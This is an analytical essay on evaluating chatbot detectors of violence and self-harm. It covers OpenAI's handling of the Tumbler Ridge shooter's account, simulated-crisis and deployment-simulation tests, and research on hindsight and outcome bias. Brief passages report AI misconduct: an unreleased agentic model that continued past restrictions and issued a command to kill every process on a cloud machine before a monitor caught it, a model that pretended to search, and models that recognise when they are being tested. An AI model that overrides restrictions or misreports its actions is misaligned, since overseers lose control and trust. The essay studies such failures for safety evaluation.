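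A more sensitive detector might not have changed much by itself. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the parents sued, describes human review only for users who were planning to harm others. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was adjusting their thresholds. Those adjustments would improve the automatic blocking of harmful replies, but they would not by themselves lead anyone to read the flagged messages.

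### Tumbler Ridge

In the Tumbler Ridge case, people did read the flag. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. The Wall Street Journal had already reported on the company's internal debate, in a story that Israel National News and Fortune (2026) summarise. Most of what the public knows about the chats comes from a magazine investigation and lawsuits.

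| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Van Rootselaar tells ChatGPT about violent thoughts | Allegation in lawsuits |
| June 2025 | She describes gun violence over several days | Press reports |
| June 2025 | An automated system flags her account and staff review it | OpenAI's statements |
| June 2025 | About a dozen staff debate telling the police. Some urge it, and leaders decide against it | Press reports. OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral and made none |
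| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account | OpenAI's statements |
| After the ban | She uses a second account, which OpenAI finds only once her name is public | OpenAI's statements |
| 10 February 2026 | She kills eight people and herself | Police |
| By late September 2026 | OpenAI faces 37 lawsuits over the shooting, and another from British Columbia | Press reports |
| September 2026 | The magazine *Mother Jones* publishes an account of the chats | Undisclosed sources |
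| December 2026 | Unredacted court filings quote the chats | Allegation in lawsuits |

OpenAI told reporters that the case did not meet its criteria for contacting the police because it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Some staff read the chats as a possible warning of real violence and urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. Lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to notify the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town.

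The chats became public slowly. Mark Follman reported in *Mother Jones* that Van Rootselaar had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarizes his investigation in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, and a Canadian site later carried his reporting as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources, according to the Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026). In December OpenAI lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, so the court filings are now a second source for the chats.

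The unredacted filings described in Johnson's *‘Barbie with a body count’* (2026) allege that in the spring of 2025 Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT she enjoyed her violent thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but had not. ChatGPT allegedly replied that dark thoughts without any intention of acting on them were more common than people realised. In other exchanges she allegedly discussed attacks on real places. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) found dozens of chats in which she planned, role-played or imagined violence.

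The general reply is surely true of most people who confess to such thoughts. But she answered that she enjoyed them and had considered acting on them, which is more worrying than an ordinary confession, and a careful reader could have noticed that in 2025. The dozens of violent chats are harder to judge because, as OpenAI notes, people may bring up violence in fictional, historical or political contexts, and some harmless users must have written dozens of violent stories with ChatGPT.

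ChatGPT's messages can mislead too. According to the filings, it told her that she had moved from fantasy into reality, which looks like recognition of the danger. But chatbots often write melodramatically. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than a third of the chatbots' messages credited the user or their ideas with grand significance. Someone would have to check how often ChatGPT writes such lines to people who are only acting out a story.

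### What the reviewers could see in June 2025

O'Leary says that OpenAI made its decision on what it "could see at that time". Some of the material in the filings did not exist yet. Johnson dates one exchange to six months before the shooting, about August 2025, which is two months after the ban, so it presumably took place on the second account. Several of the most alarming exchanges in Johnson's report have no date. A fair judgement of the June decision should consider only exchanges from before the ban, but a reader who goes through the whole log in December 2026 will find it hard to disregard the later ones.

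OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed this user's second account. O'Leary does not say whether the violence detector that had flagged her first account also flagged the later messages on the second. If it didn't, the detector caught her once and then missed her, perhaps when the danger was greater. The detector would still appear successful on a test set that included only the June chats.

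### How much the staff's warning proves

The staff reportedly urged a referral about eight months before the shooting, so the outcome could not have influenced them. That makes their judgement better evidence than anything a journalist or expert witness concludes from the log today. It shows that the chats looked dangerous to people whose job was to read such chats, which counts against the idea that the danger is visible only in retrospect.

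A smaller problem is that the Wall Street Journal published its story after the shooting, and people who remember objecting may remember objecting more strongly than they did. Messages the staff wrote in June 2025 would be much better evidence, and some may become public through the lawsuits.

Outcome selection is a bigger problem. The debate made the news because of the shooting. If staff urged a referral in 300 other cases that year and none of those users hurt anyone, their warning about Van Rootselaar was one of 301, and leaders had some reason to discount it. Leaders should have listened if staff had urged a referral in only three others. Both sides made their judgement before the outcome, and it would be unfair to credit the side that turned out to be right without looking at each side's record. OpenAI could compile that record from its own files by listing every case in which a reviewer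 argued for a referral and what happened next.

The size of the debate is weak evidence of how many similar cases there were. A company would not normally gather a dozen people to argue about an account unless it stood out. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has only a few people to go through millions of messages, and that they are falling behind. A team this stretched could not have held many such debates, so the number of similar cases was probably nearer to dozens than to tens of thousands, though this is only an outsider's guess.

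Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, makes the best case for the company. He accepts that in hindsight a referral would have been better than a ban, but argues that OpenAI should answer for its process and whether it followed that process. Judging the company this way means setting the outcome aside, a difficulty psychologists have studied using cases about a therapist's duty to warn. Geist also worries that if the threshold for reporting is too low, users who would never hurt anyone, and whom the public never hears about, could face police investigations "or worse". Companies would also have a reason to monitor everyone more closely, and the same standard could spread to email and text messages.

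His worry about innocent users is a strong one, but only OpenAI knows the number it depends on, which is how many accounts looked as bad as Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. His argument about process is weaker now than when he made it, because the contents of the chats have since become public. If the messages that reviewers saw before the ban included serious talk of attacking a real place, OpenAI may have misapplied its own rule, and having a good process on paper would not excuse that. Knowing the dates of the exchanges would do much to settle this.

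### The new criteria and the 200 referrals

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral. Its reviewers now take into account that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means or timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had made the change "several months ago" and that under the new protocol it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI described the criteria again in April.

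That claim is an evaluation built from a single incident. It is more convincing if OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting, because then nobody could have fitted them to this user. The wording of the letter suggests that it did, but Global News asked exactly when the change was made and got no answer. The claim also comes from people who knew what she went on to do, and flexible criteria leave more to the reviewer's judgement, which makes hindsight bias more likely. To check the claim, OpenAI could remove the identifying details from the June file, mix it with other accounts banned for violent content, and see whether reviewers who don't recognise the case pick it out.

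OpenAI reported in an October 2026 post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. The figure is not broken down by outcome or place, and there is no earlier quarter to compare it with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

Together, O'Leary's claim and this figure give a rough ceiling on the number Geist's argument depends on. If OpenAI would now refer an account like Van Rootselaar's, its 200-odd referrals should include every equally or more alarming account it found that quarter. That is about 15 referrals a week among more than 800 million weekly users. Referring her in 2025 might therefore have meant referring several hundred other people over a year, but not tens of thousands.

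The ceiling is reliable only if the claim behind it is true. Reviewers who see an unfamiliar account with similar chats may still decide against a referral, in which case the true number is higher. Some users may also have become more guarded after the news coverage. Several hundred police inquiries is still a lot if only one of those people would have attacked anyone. Many people would probably accept that many inquiries to prevent eight deaths, especially if most ended with a polite conversation, but people who have had armed police at the door because of a short story might not.

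### Figures the promised report would need

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, and according to Bot Mutiny it will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data". Geist had asked for annual totals of disclosures to the police. The October figure is such a total for one quarter, and a company that referred 200 dangerous people would report the same number as a company that referred 200 novelists. For outsiders to judge the detector, the data would have to include:

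- how many accounts the automated system scanned, and how many it flagged for possible violence;
- how many flagged accounts reviewers dismissed, banned or referred, and how often a reviewer argued for a referral and lost;
- what the police found after each referral, such as a weapon, a plan or no cause for concern;
- how many flagged users committed serious violence within a stated period, with separate counts for those OpenAI referred and those it did not;
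- how many people who committed serious violence had used ChatGPT without any flag;
- how long before the violence each flag came;
- the date of every change to the flagging thresholds and referral criteria, with separate counts before and after it.

The fourth item would give the precision of the flags, although a referral that prevented an attack would look like a false alarm. Calculating sensitivity also requires the fifth item, which is the hardest to get right. OpenAI can look for an attacker's account only after learning the attacker's name, and it may fail to match the name to an account. Any count of missed cases will therefore be too low, which will make the sensitivity that outsiders calculate from it too high.

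Examples can't replace these counts. The October post links to two news stories in which a referral made a difference. Both may well be real successes, but OpenAI chose them because they ended well. Lawyers also select cases by outcome, choosing ones that ended badly.

Six months is also too short a period to count harm. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar about eight months before the shooting. If the company had published a report that autumn on the first half of 2025, she would have appeared in it as a banned user who had hurt nobody. Each report would need to record what the users flagged in earlier reports had done since.

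## Replayed failures, simulated crises and ordinary traffic as test material

Developers cannot wait a year to see what happens to each user before they release a model, so they test on conversations they already have or can create. In 2026 they used recordings of past failures, simulated crises and random samples of ordinary traffic. How developers choose the cases, and whether they include harmless ones for comparison, largely determines what a test can estimate.

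### Replayed failures

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods. In internal trials, the model sometimes kept going past restrictions where earlier models had stopped, and the company's existing tests had not caught this. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model further. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. Like a conversation-level risk detector, the monitor looks for danger in a long sequence whose individual steps may seem fine, though it watches an AI agent rather than a distressed person.

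OpenAI found that improving on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is the best argument for the method, because an incident-derived evaluation is useful even if its sample is biased, as long as better scores on it go with less trouble later. But OpenAI gave no figures and changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed. OpenAI had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but this is reassuring only if serious cases used to be common enough for a few weeks of limited use to produce one.

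OpenAI's test of the new safeguards is weaker evidence. The company re-created a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. Every situation had already produced misbehaviour, so the test can at best estimate sensitivity. OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying such failures, which makes catching them again easier than catching new ones. It notes that the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way twice, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. A drop in misbehaviour during the replay would therefore prove little, as with the rerun of GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*. The share of unwanted actions caught would be more informative, but OpenAI did not publish it.

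The severity grades may also contain some outcome bias. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on one cloud machine, but the command timed out. The graders may well have been right to call this minor if their reason was that the damage would have stayed on one machine, but if their reason was that nothing happened, they were judging the result.

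OpenAI published no false-alarm rate. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and said it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so there were presumably a fair number of false alarms. It could probably estimate the rate roughly from its logs. When the monitor pauses a session, the user looks at what the model did and can let it continue, so the share of pauses that users override approximates the share of flags that are wrong. That estimate would be too high if users approve real misbehaviour because they want the job finished. This method is less useful for testing a suicide detector, because the user's next message rarely shows whether the danger was real.

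### Simulated crises

In May 2026 OpenAI tested its safety updates for ChatGPT, including the notes on earlier conversations, using simulated high-risk conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

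OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and without them the gains are hard to interpret. An improvement of 50% could take the rate of safe responses from 20% to 30%, which removes an eighth of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate can't have been above 67%, so the older version must have failed in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm conversations. The smaller gain of 16% could have removed nearly two-thirds of the failures if the rate rose from 80% to 93%.

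Even with the starting rates, we could learn little from the test about detection in real use. All of its conversations warranted caution, so it can't measure false alarms. Suppose a new version detects 90% of dangerous conversations instead of 60%, but only because it flags conversations more readily, and its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Its sensitivity has improved by 50%, but when the harm is rare, each flag is nearly seven times less likely to be right. The dialogues also contain the warning signs their designers thought of, and real users may give different ones or none.

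OpenAI compared responses in ordinary chats with and without the safety notes and found no meaningful user preference, which suggests that the notes do little harm to the average chat. The comparison doesn't measure how often ChatGPT writes a note about someone who was never in danger, or becomes guarded with a novelist. If that happened in one ordinary chat in 1,000, a comparison of 5,000 pairs would include about five such chats, too few to shift the result. At that rate, if 800 million weekly users had one chat each, it would happen 800,000 times a week.

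The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages cover only the notes ChatGPT wrote, so they leave out conversations that should have led to a note but didn't.

A later claim is better balanced. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones, which a model cannot do just by becoming more cautious.

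*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a public test from the mental-health company Spring Health, includes harmless cases. A language model plays 100 invented users, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and ten, the control group, at no risk. The users also differ in how much they disclose. Within each risk level, the designers assigned traits such as social isolation and financial stress at random, so loneliness alone does not indicate who is in danger. A second model grades the chatbot being tested on criteria that include whether it detects risk, asks about it and guides the user to human help. Under the grading guide, a false alarm counts as a fault, but a milder one than missing real risk.

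Ten controls can expose a chatbot that treats every user as at risk, but they can't establish a low false-positive rate. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per invented user, which gives 20 harmless conversations. A chatbot that raised no false alarms in them could still have a false-positive rate of about 14%. At-risk users are also heavily overrepresented. Nine in ten users in the set are at some risk, while Stamatis and colleagues found risky content in only 1% of conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Belli and colleagues warn against using the risk-detection grade alone as a measure of accuracy.

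Varying how much simulated users disclose is valuable because few reticent people appear in incident records, but it is hard to do. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that its early simulated users were too direct and forthcoming to be realistic. In a later study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations with ten simulated users. Their ratings of disclosure as low, moderate or high matched the designers' intention only 36.5% of the time, barely above the roughly one third expected from guessing. Their ratings of risk level matched 71.6% of the time.

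A chatbot that did well with the supposedly reticent users in that version may therefore have been talking to fairly open ones. The current version has ten times as many users, and the match may have improved. Bentley and colleagues want the test tried on real conversations, including sets in which suicide risk is closer to its usual frequency.

### Ordinary traffic

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses real conversations chosen at random rather than for how they turned out. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as unsafe help with self-harm or reinforcing a delusion. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often it will occur in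 use. After release, the researchers run the same check on real traffic to measure the forecast's accuracy. *DelusionEval* replays conversations in much the same way, but its rates can't serve as forecasts because its conversations were selected for bad behaviour.

The team fixed its main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so hindsight could not have shaped them. Using real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real or replayed conversations. None of those traditional tests simulated a mental-health crisis, but a chatbot that can recognise a simulated crisis may behave better in it than it would with a real person.

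Williams and colleagues also measured how much outcome selection can mislead. OpenAI drew its Challenging Prompts from real traffic, choosing ones that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three model releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, there were 13 cases where its rate in actual use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests on random traffic predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while tests on the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance.

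The gap is based on few cases. Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any of the hard prompts. Excluding extremism, the past failures were right in seven of ten cases and random traffic in nine.

The self-harm results show what can go wrong. The middle column of the table gives the share of unsafe replies to prompts chosen from past failures, and the last column gives the rate OpenAI later measured in ordinary use.

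| Model | Unsafe replies to past-failure prompts | Unsafe replies in ordinary use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 3.7 |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate fell by 72% on the hard prompts but by 26% in use. The 26% figure is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 sample contained only about ten unsafe replies.

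Past failures can still help to estimate rates if a developer knows how earlier scores related to earlier use. Williams and colleagues worked out that relation from the three older models and applied it to GPT-5.4. For self-harm, the resulting estimate was 4.5 per 100,000, which was closer to the real rate than Deployment Simulation's 5.5. Deployment Simulation was more accurate for six of the nine kinds of content. The conversion also requires production data, and its estimates can be badly wrong. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, it gave 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4.

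Deployment Simulation also makes large errors. It underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search by a factor of 21. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it did no better on average than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. But it beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI now reports both kinds of test for some models, as in its system card for GPT-5.5.

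Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used the public WildChat dataset instead. They had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of its conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. Although the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were surprisingly good. They were within about threefold of the production rates on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

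A threefold error is often tolerable. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a base rate estimate off by that much would put the detector's precision between 0.03% and 0.27% instead of at 0.09%, which would not change what a developer should do about a flag.

WildChat is much less useful for long conversations. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled have two user messages or fewer, and 3% contain only a greeting. Akpinar and colleagues found few flags in WildChat, but that is weak evidence of how often their detectors would wrongly flag someone who talks to a chatbot about loneliness for three weeks.

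### Why random samples contain so few rare harms

The expected number of harmful cases in a random sample is the sample size times the base rate. The table shows this number for samples as large as those in these studies, assuming one conversation in 100,000 preceded serious harm.

| Sample | Conversations | Expected harmful cases | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded review by Stamatis and colleagues | 600 | 0.006 | 99.4% |
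| Whole audit by Stamatis and colleagues | 20,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| WildChat sample of Sheahan and Carroll | 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| All conversations in Williams and colleagues | 1.3 million | 13 | under 0.001% |

Thirteen cases would still be too few to measure sensitivity well. If a detector caught nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 39% to 91%. Estimating sensitivity to within ten percentage points can take about 100 harmful cases, which would require about 10 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a similar limit for its method, which can't be expected to measure chatbot misbehaviour rarer than one message in 200,000.

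A language model can read 10 million conversations, but people would need more than 400 working years to do so at five minutes each. In the first half of a far smaller audit by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians read every conversation that the language model judge had flagged in at least one of four runs and that the app's own classifier had missed. This gave them 276 conversations to read out of 10,000, and 231 of those contained no sign of suicide risk or self-injury. The clinicians could not keep up, so the researchers required flags in three of the four runs for the next 10,000.

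Random samples are much better for measuring false positives, because nearly everything in them is harmless. If a detector flagged none of 1.3 million ordinary conversations, its false-positive rate would almost certainly be below three in a million. OpenAI used its sample to study how chatbots behave, but it could also run its violence and self-harm detectors on the same conversations and publish the flag rates.

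Even these samples leave out some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone hiding a plan might well prefer a Temporary Chat, and the rule about files would probably have excluded the conversation in which Adam Raine uploaded a photograph on the day he died. To find rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this by weighting, but weighting can't make up for conversations that were never eligible for the sample.

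## Experiments in which people judge the same case with and without its outcome

However the conversations in a test are chosen, someone has to read them and decide which messages were warnings. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome changes such judgements. They give two groups the same account of a case, tell only one group the outcome, and compare the answers. If they assign people to the groups at random, any difference beyond chance comes from knowing the outcome.

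### The war between the British and the Gurkhas

The standard design comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), in which students in Israel read about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, and the British suffered several defeats before they learned caution. One group of students learned nothing about the result. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different one of four possible outcomes as what had happened, so three groups were told something false. All the students then gave probabilities, adding up to 100%, for the four outcomes.

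The table gives the average answers of the English-speaking students, who were in groups of 20.

| Outcome | Readers who knew no outcome | Readers who believed this outcome had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, with 367 students in all. Students who were told an outcome rated it more likely than uninformed students did in every one of the 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it, and the odds rose most for outcomes that uninformed students thought least likely. Only 2.1% of the informed students thought the outcome had been inevitable, giving it a probability of 100%. Uninformed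 students gave even the least likely outcome a 6.3% chance, so we can't assume these figures hold for a harm that follows one conversation in 100,000.

Fischhoff also found that the outcome changed which facts readers considered relevant, and this result matters more for anyone labelling transcripts. He split each passage into separate facts and asked how relevant each had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", compared with 4.28 from readers who weren't told the outcome and 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkhas had won. The last group gave 5.89 to the remark that the British campaign was not glorious, compared with 4.50 from readers who weren't told the outcome. The groups were small, so single ratings are noisy, but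 the outcome changed the pattern of ratings in every version of the experiment. The average rating changed little, because readers rated some facts as more relevant and others as less.

Someone who marks the warning signs in a transcript makes the same kind of judgement. A labeller who knows that the user in the earlier example died may read her remark about the car as a farewell and give little weight to a message in which she booked a dentist's appointment for the following week. The test set then leaves out the message that would have reassured a reader at the time.

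Labellers who try to ignore the outcome may still be influenced by it. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely on average than students who hadn't been told it. Their relevance ratings shifted too. He asked another 94 to guess what uninformed students elsewhere had answered, and those who knew an outcome overestimated its probability by 8.7 points. A court or developer does something similar when it asks whether a reasonable reviewer would have seen the danger.

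Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the probability of various events on the trips. Afterwards, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

### How large the effect usually is

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists three attempts, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. A Brazilian team repeated the same experiment with 431 people and reported in 2025 that judgements made with and without the outcome did not differ significantly.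 When the team pooled all its comparisons, the effect was d = 0.12, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

The Brazilian result fits a small effect at least as well as it fits no effect. If the participants were split evenly into five groups, each group had about 86 people, and comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only effects above roughly d = 0.4. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related experiment, in which people read about a scientific study and judge how likely its result was. With 608 participants, they found an average effect of d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

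That is close to the average in the wider literature. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement, equivalent to d = 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and got d = 0.39. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't know it. The earlier meta-analysis found a smaller effect among people familiar with the task, but the later one did not confirm this, so experience is an unreliable safeguard.

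A modest shift in estimated probability changes labels mainly near the threshold. Suppose labellers mark a message as a warning if they put the chance of danger above 30%, and hindsight adds ten percentage points to their estimates. Messages they would have put at 5% or 90% keep the same label, but those between 20% and 30% become warnings. Few labels would change in a set of blatant threats. The bias should be worst for the hints and ambiguous remarks that a conversation-level detector is supposed to classify well.

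### Good decisions with bad endings

Fischhoff's students judged how likely an event had been. Knowing the outcome can also bias a reviewer's judgment of whether someone decided well, even when the probabilities are fixed. Baron and Hershey tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) by stating the odds. In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. Success would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Twenty American students rated the quality of the thinking behind 15 such decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

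Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher when the outcome was a success. This probably understates the bias, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

Because the physician might have known something the description left out, Baron and Hershey also ran a version with 40 students and simple gambles. A fair roulette wheel settled the result, and the decision-maker knew nothing more than the students did. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even gave lower ratings to people who turned down a gamble that would have won.

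Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, an effect of d = 1.10. When the patient made the decision himself, the effect was d = 0.77. Both effects are much larger than the usual hindsight effect, though they come from a single scenario. No group read the case without an ending, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

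Most of Baron and Hershey's students agreed that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision. Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought they should, although they answered after rating the decision and may have been justifying their ratings. Only 44 participants said the outcome should probably or definitely be left out, and even they showed a bias of d = 0.64. A panel reviewing how a company handled a flagged user would therefore need explicit instructions about what to judge, and the instructions alone probably wouldn't be enough.

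### Doctors, psychiatrists and judges

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured, some temporarily and some permanently. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury, so that a temporary injury became a plausible permanent one and vice versa. The 112 practising anaesthetists who reviewed the cases didn't know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

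Changing the injury in a case from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study had been harmed, so these figures reflect the effect of worse harm. A comparison with unharmed patients might have shown a larger effect. Caplan and colleagues asked for an overall impression of reasonable practice and gave no checklist, which leaves more room for the outcome to influence the rating.

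*Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (Labine and Labine, 1996) describes an experiment closer to the disputes about chatbots. Under the Tarasoff court decision in the United States, therapists who judge a patient dangerous must take steps to protect potential victims. Labine and Labine gave 297 community residents case descriptions in which a therapist had treated a potentially dangerous patient. The patient then became violent, did not become violent, or had no stated outcome. This design has the baseline that Aiyer and colleagues lacked. Residents who read that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable, and were more likely to find the therapist negligent. The residents stood in for a jury, but professional judges showed a similar bias in an experiment described in Palo Alto University's *Negligence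 Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Judges who knew that harm had occurred found it more foreseeable, and so were more likely to find negligence.

Another American experiment, with 235 psychiatrists, had more mixed results. Each psychiatrist read two short hospital charts. One described a man with suicidal thoughts whom an emergency-room psychiatrist had sent home, and the other described an inpatient with homicidal thoughts whom a psychiatrist had released. Half of the participants also read that the first patient had shot himself two days later and that the second had killed someone within five days. All participants got a reminder to rely only on the chart. Those who knew the outcomes rated the risk at the time of release as significantly higher in both cases, but they were not significantly more likely to call the care negligent.

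Knowing the outcome significantly shifted risk ratings among general psychiatrists, but not among members of a professional body for forensic psychiatry, who are used to having their opinions challenged in court. Forensic training may protect against the bias. But these members also gave higher risk ratings than general psychiatrists when they didn't know the outcome, so their ratings had less room to rise.

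Experienced reviewers can also disagree a great deal when all of them know the outcome. In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, 14 internists wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals (*Errors in the report on medical errors?*, 2001). They judged that 22.7% of the deaths could have been prevented with optimal care, but only 6% were "probably or definitely" preventable (KFF Health News, *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*). The reviewers often disagreed about which deaths these were. The study can't measure hindsight bias because every reviewer knew the patient had died, but it shows how much a count of "preventable" cases depends on how the question is worded and who answers it.

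The share of deaths judged preventable also depends on how many reviewers must agree. Suppose three reviewers each call 6% of deaths preventable and agree no more often than chance. About 17% of the deaths count as preventable if one vote is enough, but about 1% do if two are required. Real reviewers agree more often than chance, which narrows the gap, but a developer who reports the share of transcripts in which reviewers found clear warnings should still say how many reviewers had to agree.

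Reviewers can also lean towards leniency. A critic writing for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) suspected that some of the internists wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that medicine was safer than the headlines suggested. The critic also noted that the internists' 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier study that had caused much of the alarm. A company's staff might have a similar motive when they review chats that their employer failed to act on.

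### What reduces the bias

In most of these experiments, warning people does little to reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome reduced the shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2, and the psychiatrists' judgments shifted despite the reminder. *Hindsight bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) summarises a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski that used a lawsuit about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. Participants were to consider precautions necessary if the risk of a flood was above 10%. Among those given only the facts the city had at the time, 76% thought precautions were unnecessary, so at most 24% thought they were necessary. Among those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who were also explicitly warned about hindsight bias, 56% did.

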